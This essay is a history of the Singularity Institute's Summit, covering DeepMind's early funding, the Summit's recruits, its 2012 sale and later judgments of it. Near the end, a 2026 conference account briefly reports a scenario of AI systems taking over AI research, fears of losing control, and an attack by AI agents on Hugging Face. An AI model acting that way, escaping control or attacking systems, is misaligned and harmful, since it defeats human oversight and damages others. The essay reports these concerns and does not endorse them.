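The Summit's most consequential result may have been an investment in DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as a person. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Shane Legg, a New Zealand AI theorist, were starting the company with Mustafa Suleyman when they both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010.

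Legg already took the danger seriously. Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis appeared in 2026, described a 2009 lecture by Legg in an interview with Ferriss (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and warned that people might not be able to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he repeated the question and giggled. Mallaby called this the speech that caused the founding of DeepMind. MIRI first lists Legg as a speaker in 2010, so neither his worry nor the plan for DeepMind came from appearing at the Summit.

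The founders still needed money, and few investors wanted to pay for research with no product in sight. According to a passage Ferriss read aloud from the biography, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought AGI had a "deeply religious aspect".

Thiel was a more promising target. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit. Hodson called the lecture "an alibi", since Hassabis needed one minute with Thiel. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for the article, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously. But according to Business Insider, Hassabis later gave The New York Times a similar account, saying he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year".

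In his lecture, Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried two routes to AGI. Some wrote down rules for thinking, which had not worked, and others tried to copy the brain's wiring. He compared the second group to people who take a computer's transistors apart to learn how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed borrowing the brain's methods instead, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. His opening slide showed the DeepMind logo, the first public mention of the company. Legg spoke about how to measure intelligence, and neither of their talk titles mentioned danger.

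Hassabis made the pitch at a party at Thiel's home. He had learned that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. According to Business Insider, Thiel was impressed enough to meet all three founders the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson puts the investment at £1.4 million of a £2 million first round, or 70 per cent. The two figures agree at the late 2010 exchange rate of about $1.60 to the pound.

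*Book Review* (2026), a review of Mallaby's biography on the blog Millicosm, describes how Hassabis and Legg, two newcomers from London, met Thiel. Legg, who already knew the Institute's circle, took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. This is plausible, since Thiel had been backing Yudkowsky's Institute for more than four years. Mallaby dates the pitch to August 2010, the month of the Summit, so the party at Thiel's house was almost certainly a gathering for that weekend. The conference itself met in a hall beside San Francisco Bay.

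The link between the Summit and the investment is therefore strong, but it is harder to say what would have happened without the Summit. Yudkowsky could have introduced the founders to Thiel at some other time, so the Institute's acquaintance with Thiel may have mattered more than the conference. Hassabis was also persistent and might have found another investor. But he evidently thought a speaking slot was worth a year of effort, and he had no comparable investor waiting. Without the Summit, it seems most likely that the company would have started later or on a smaller scale.

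When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for about $600 million by Hodson's account, the founders obtained a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to one of Hodson's sources, it gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Neither company published the names of the board's members. The agreement can be cited as evidence that the Summit helped the cause of AI safety, since founders with no interest in the danger are unlikely to have asked for it.

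Millicosm's reviewer calls the oversight plan "a complete failure" because the committee no longer exists and Google has fully absorbed the laboratory. The reviewer also describes DeepMind's founders as "the team that would inaugurate the AI race". DeepMind taught programs to play Atari games partly by having them replay stored experience, much as Hassabis had described on stage. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players, about a decade earlier than experts had expected. Elon Musk, who had owned a small stake in DeepMind, helped found a rival, OpenAI, in 2015.

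There is better evidence that the investment sped up AI than that it made AI safer. Its effect on the pace of AI was limited, though, because the surge of interest in neural networks after 2012 began with an image-recognition program that Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto developed independently of the Summit. Thiel worried that the singularity would come too slowly, and he did not invest to slow AI down. According to Less Wrong's *Book review* of the same biography, he liked DeepMind partly because backing it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

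DeepMind received about nine times the $250,000 that Thiel gave the Institute in roughly the same period. Hodson reports that the early investors made a 5,000 per cent return when Google bought the company.

### People who were already interested

Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, was supporting the Institute before he first spoke at a Summit. Timelines records that he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the Institute up to a total of $125,000 from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. He spoke at the Summits of 2011 and 2012, the first of them nine months after the matching offer closed. He later gave large sums to work on AI risk, but the dates do not support counting him among the conference's recruits.

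Tallinn has said in interviews that Yudkowsky's online writing first drew him in. He could have watched or attended an earlier Summit, and the conference may have helped keep him involved. But he was already a donor to the Institute by the time it put him on stage, and his appearance did more to raise the Summit's standing than to increase his interest. He also invested in DeepMind. By his own account, his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

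The evidence that the Summit brought in Chris Olah is weaker still. Olah later became one of the best-known researchers in interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside neural networks, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He was at the 2012 Summit because he was a Thiel Fellow, one of the young people whom Thiel paid to pursue projects outside university, and he appeared in a session with other fellows. MIRI's list shows that he took part, but it gives no reason to think that the weekend changed what he worked on.

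Peter Norvig's case is more suggestive. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, with Stuart Russell. The third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky, according to Timelines. Few computer scientists had heard of Yudkowsky's institute, and the mention mattered more than a good deal of press coverage. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit, where Yudkowsky gave "The Challenge of Friendly AI".

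Norvig may have learned about Friendly AI at the Summit, but the order of events is only weak evidence that he did. He worked a short drive from the Institute's offices and could have read Yudkowsky's papers at any time, and Russell may have been the one who wanted the passage. At most, the Summit probably made it easier for Russell and Norvig to treat the subject as one that serious people discussed.

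### Less Wrong as the other way in

The Institute also found people through Less Wrong, a website about how to reason better. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009, using essays he had first written for the blog Overcoming Bias. In its report on that year, which Timelines quotes, the Institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many participants in its new Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered the organisation there.

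In that statement, the Institute was praising its own project and gave no numbers, but it did name a route and a group of people who took it in the site's first year. Its 2011 plan was vaguer about whom the Summit had brought in.

Yudkowsky planned to recruit through rationality before either the website or the conference existed. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about how to think.

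Luke Muehlhauser explained the reasoning in February 2013, in comments on Joshua Fox's Less Wrong post *The Singularity Wars* (2013). He said the Institute wasn't finding or creating enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways" by writing about high technology, so Yudkowsky turned to building a community around good thinking. Once enough of its members understood that "value is fragile", the Institute went back to promoting its ideas about AI. The phrase means that a future could lose most of what makes it good if a powerful machine's goals left out even part of what people care about.

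Muehlhauser was describing the Institute's writing and did not mention the Summit. He was also repeating history from before he arrived as an intern in April 2011. But the Summit drew its audience with the same material he thought had failed, from driverless cars to longer lives. Someone who enjoyed those talks had no particular reason to start worrying about a machine's goals, while a person who had read hundreds of pages of Yudkowsky on errors in reasoning was already familiar with the Institute's way of thinking.

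Fox had doubted that the Institute needed another way to recruit people, because he had found its website by chance in 2005 and assumed others would too. Muehlhauser agreed that "many useful and non-crazy people" had come through the writings about AI. He named Fox and two others, one of them Evans, who had matched donations alongside Tallinn. But there had not been enough of them, and Fox conceded that the rationality work "did a much better job of bringing in good people".

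Fox saw the Summit differently, as the Institute's "premier PR mechanism". He said it gathered "geek heroes" whose presence tacitly endorsed the Institute's seriousness, if not its views. If he was right, counting recruits understates the conference's influence. A Less Wrong reader considering working for an obscure charity may have been reassured that Norvig and Chalmers had spoken at its event. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require testimony from recruits.

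There also seems to be no known survey or donor record naming the Summit as the place where a major supporter first encountered the Institute. By contrast, Timelines reports that several of the Institute's larger donors first came across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in February 2010.

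## The sale in 2012 and the judgments since

By the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute had sold the Summit, and Luke Muehlhauser thought the Institute had attracted enough supporters to change its priorities. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he used the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and wrote that twelve years of building a movement, through the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes, had produced a pool of qualified researchers whom the Institute could hire if donors would pay for them.

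### What Singularity University bought

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had launched Singularity University to teach leaders about fast-moving technologies. It approached the Institute in late 2011, and the sale closed a year later. In a press release of 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it was taking over the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web domain singularity.org. The Institute would choose a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years. Muehlhauser said the money would help the Institute expand its technical research, and that the Institute was looking for "mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists".

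The buyer planned a bigger conference built around the eight tracks it already taught. One track covered AI and robotics, and the others included energy and design.

In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser credited Michael Vassar with making the Summit valuable enough to sell, and called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit". Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, left the Institute around the same time.

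Neither organisation announced a price. Muehlhauser called the proceeds "a sizable chunk of funding". MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) told donors that most of the money would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers rather than daily operations.

The Institute's accounts allow a rough guess at what Singularity University paid. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research* gives tax-filing totals that show revenue rising from $946,356 in 2011 to $1,633,946 in 2012. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists about $1.66 million in donations for the year from March 2013, up about 75 per cent, so the previous year's donations came to roughly $0.9 million. That leaves about $0.7 million of the 2012 revenue from other sources, including tickets for the October Summit and whatever Singularity University had paid by the end of December.

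Revenue in 2013 was $1,722,383, with a similar gap of about $0.6 million. The largest gift on MIRI's list, $525,000 in cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb, arrived only around January 2014, and donations from early 2013 would fill some of the gap. These totals are consistent with a price in the hundreds of thousands of dollars but don't establish one. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to the full filings and accountants' reports for both years, which might give an exact figure.

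### From outreach to mathematics

The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. In April, MIRI (2013) explained that it had once done research, rationality training and the Summit, but would now do only research. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training. After months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, the staff had also decided to put less effort into public outreach and to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

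They had tried this out in November 2012, when four people, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, spent a week on one problem. The participants thought their result was worth one to three papers. When MIRI posted a draft of its first mathematical result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented within hours. Muehlhauser said in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that mathematics had gained academic attention much faster than philosophy or forecasting.

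MIRI also had evidence that publicity was a poor way to find donors. It asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the organisation. Of the roughly 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or Less Wrong, and four named his Harry Potter novel. MIRI did not break down the remaining ten or so, some of whom may have come through the Summit. The survey could also have missed people the conference attracted, because some supporters bought tickets instead of donating.

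By June 2014, other organisations could do the outreach. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most of it to institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, and to Stuart Russell, the co-author of Norvig's textbook.

MIRI's research got mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, commissioned reviews from eight academics in 2016 and concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its main agenda. It also thought, more tentatively, that this agenda could do little to reduce the danger compared with other work it might support. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead. In 2017, after a machine-learning researcher praised one of MIRI's papers, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years, according to Timelines.

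### What supporters thought of the sale

Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Institute, welcomed the sale. In a February 2013 post, he called the Summit the Institute's main publicity tool but wrote that it had been "always off-topic". Speakers had talked about whatever technology interested them, and even the Institute's own people had often strayed from the intelligence explosion into rationality and scientific method. He thought the conference suited Singularity University better, because the university promoted the kind of enthusiasm for new gadgets that Yudkowsky called "technoyay".

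Fox was pleased that the two organisations had not fought over the word "Singularity". He cited the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining is easy, property ends up with whoever values it most. The Institute preferred Singularity University's money to keeping the word.

A donor commenting as Larks was "delighted" by the sale and expected to give more because of it. Larks had found it bizarre that the Institute gave stage time to people who did not really agree with it. Robin Hanson had made nearly the opposite complaint in 2009, when he objected that hardly anyone on the programme would challenge the Institute's claims. Both complaints make sense, because most of the guests neither supported the Institute's mission nor argued with it.

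### The charge of futurist hype

A harsher judgment is that the Summit made scientists less willing to take AI risk seriously, because it presented the danger alongside predictions they thought silly. Outsiders might have confused the Institute's views with Kurzweil's, been put off by the talks on immortality, or disliked the name.

People did confuse the two organisations. When supporters discussed the new name in 2013, one recalled telling a man that Singularity University had bought the Summit. The man then sent a sales pitch congratulating the wrong organisation on the purchase. Another supporter said that almost every journalist mixed up the two. Fox had heard graduates of Singularity University say they had been "at Singularity last week".

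The Institute had helped to cause this mix-up. It had made Kurzweil the star of its conference and listed him as a board member between 2007 and 2010. Muehlhauser later read the minutes and concluded that, because of a miscommunication, Kurzweil had not known he was on the board for most of that time. But Kurzweil had published the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, so an organization called the Singularity Institute would have had this problem even without the conference. None of these stories involves a researcher who dismissed AI risk because of the mix-up.

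Judging by the titles in MIRI's archive, about a dozen Summit talks were on extending life, regrowing the body or copying brains into computers, compared with nine on AI risk. At the 2011 Summit, Yudkowsky spoke on open problems in Friendly AI, and Dmitry Itskov, a Russian entrepreneur, presented "Project 'Immortality 2045'".

It is harder to show that such talks did any damage. The best-known complaint from inside the movement, a 2010 Less Wrong post called *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, mainly blamed Yudkowsky's habit of implying that hardly anyone else could do his work, rather than the talks. Its author, a graduate student in pure mathematics, had met many clever people who should have cared about threats to human survival. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and the author thought this had made them less inclined to consider the subject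 at all.

Claims about immortality could have the same effect, since listeners who reject one claim may think less of everything else the speaker supports. But the post gave no count of the people affected, and Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the Institute, thought the Institute had helped the cause overall. In 2014 the author added a note that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and that its concerns, though legitimate, had mattered less than it implied.

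Better evidence comes from the AI profession. In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel of researchers to discuss the long-term future of their field. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over machines. Its members thought futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt too much on radical outcomes. Horvitz told The New York Times in July 2009 that some technologists were offering almost religious visions, which reminded him of the Rapture.

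Yet Horvitz also said that the profession had to respond sooner or later because people who worried about intelligent machines had become so vocal. The panel recommended more research on how to stop complex systems from behaving unexpectedly. Futurist publicity therefore seems to have made leading researchers wary of the subject while pushing them to discuss it. But the Summit was only one source of that publicity, and the panel doubted the idea of an intelligence explosion itself as well as the people associated with it.

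More recent critics treat AI risk and futurism as a single tradition. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build AGI grew out of a "bundle" of ideologies, rooted in eugenics, that includes transhumanism, belief in the Singularity and effective altruism. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, attacked both Kurzweil's forecasts and Yudkowsky's warnings in *More Everything Forever* (2025). The connections are older than the Summit, since the Institute had sponsored transhumanist meetings in 2004 and 2005, but a conference with Kurzweil as its main speaker made them easier to see.

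The Institute's market research suggests that its old name put some researchers off. When MIRI announced its new name, it reported that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". This was a comment on names in general, and MIRI did not publish how many people it had asked. Fox pointed out that "artificial intelligence" also had a bad reputation in the software industry after the field's disappointments in earlier decades, so the change had removed two awkward terms.

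Nick Bostrom, who had spoken at the first Summit, avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He explained that people had used it in too many senses and that it had picked up "techno-utopian" connotations irrelevant to his argument. The book reached many AI researchers whom the Institute had not reached. Better terminology may have helped, but so did Bostrom's post at Oxford, a book-length argument and two years of rapid progress in neural networks.

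The Summit's defenders can reply that AI risk had little academic standing to lose. When the conference began, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was only a year old, and there was hardly anywhere else to discuss the subject. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk got a good deal of press in late 2012, but in February 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that it still had no funding. In the January newsletter, MIRI credited Vassar with building relationships with Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark, all of whom had spoken at the Summit. MIRI was praising its own former president, but few universities were inviting these people to speak about AI risk.

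This defence is stronger for 2006 than for 2012. By Muehlhauser's count, which includes some papers delayed until 2013, the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. The annual conference on artificial general intelligence, held at Oxford that year, had a special track on the technology's effects. The staff could probably have approached academics directly somewhat earlier.

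### The conferences that followed

In April 2013, MIRI still described itself as a co-producer of the Summit, but Singularity University did not continue the original series, according to Timelines. It kept using the name, however. The encyclopedia entry *Singularity Group* lists a Singularity Summit Spain in Madrid among its events of 2024 and 2025. The same entry records that Singularity University raised $32 million from investors in 2018 and that some of its teachers complained that year about its focus on profit.

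Timelines names Effective Altruism Global as the conference that took on some of the Summit's character. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Willey, now Amy Willey Labenz, has organised the conference in some years. MIRI was involved early, and the outreach section of its *2013 in Review* lists a talk at the movement's 2013 summit. Elon Musk and Stuart Russell spoke at the 2015 event at Google's headquarters, which included a panel on the danger from AI.

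AI risk competed for attention there too, but with global poverty and animal welfare rather than longevity and nanotechnology. The audience had come to compare the importance of problems, which suited the Institute's argument better than a weekend about exciting inventions did. However, the journalist Dylan Matthews left the 2015 meeting worried that the movement was neglecting the poor in favour of AI.

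The meeting that did most to win over AI researchers was held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 and was closed to the press. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded in 2014, brought together academics and people from the AI industry. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, later called the meeting the "turning point" at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. Within weeks, Musk gave the organisers $10 million for research. Unlike most of the Summit's speakers, the guests in Puerto Rico were there to discuss AI, and they had no paying audience.

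The Summit may deserve some credit for this meeting. Timelines quotes a statement that the conference played "a key causal role in getting Max Tegmark interested" and in the creation of his institute. Tegmark gave a talk called "The future of life: a cosmic perspective" at the 2011 Summit. The statement gives no details, but it fits MIRI's claim in January 2013, more than a year before the institute existed, that Vassar had built a relationship with Tegmark. If it is right, Tegmark was a more important recruit to the field than any donor the Summit is known to have brought in.

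By October 2026, a conference about AI no longer needed famous outsiders to make concern about the danger seem respectable. The Curve, which the Golden Gate Institute for AI holds each year in Berkeley, drew a few hundred AI lab staff, researchers, activists, politicians and journalists. Much of it ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) described a mood of "fear and dread bordering on panic".

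One panel began with a scenario in which AI systems gradually take over AI research during 2027, and most people Pariser talked to seemed to find the timing believable. A friend at a major laboratory told him the companies had plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months but no reasonable plan after that. Few people in Thiel's poll at the 2009 Summit had ranked that kind of danger first, but the two audiences were very different, and by 2026 people had real incidents to worry about. One laboratory leader said an attack by OpenAI's agents on the website Hugging Face had made them much more afraid of losing control.

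### Thiel's change of mind and the word's return

Peter Thiel gave MIRI another $250,000 in the year beginning March 2013, and Timelines dates the end of his funding to 2015. In talks since 2022, he has complained that the people around Yudkowsky turned from transhumanists into Luddites. As evidence, he has cited an April 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky, having lost hope of a solution, proposed that humanity at least try to die with dignity. Yudkowsky had become gloomier, but he had been warning about badly designed AI since before the first Summit, and Thiel did not share that priority even in 2009.

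The word "singularity", which MIRI gave up, has become popular with the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" and wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon. In a conversation at Stanford published in June 2026, Demis Hassabis said that in ten years people would realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now", according to McDowell (2026). He expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which is close to what Kurzweil means by the word. He also worried about a "race to the bottom" between laboratories and asked for regulation.

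In November 2026, Fortune published a collection of articles titled "Welcome to the Singularity". One of them, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), quotes Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on whether AI can share human values, though neither uses the word "singularity" in the quoted remarks. The article's next question is whether people should merge their brains with AI, and Ray Kurzweil is the first to answer it.
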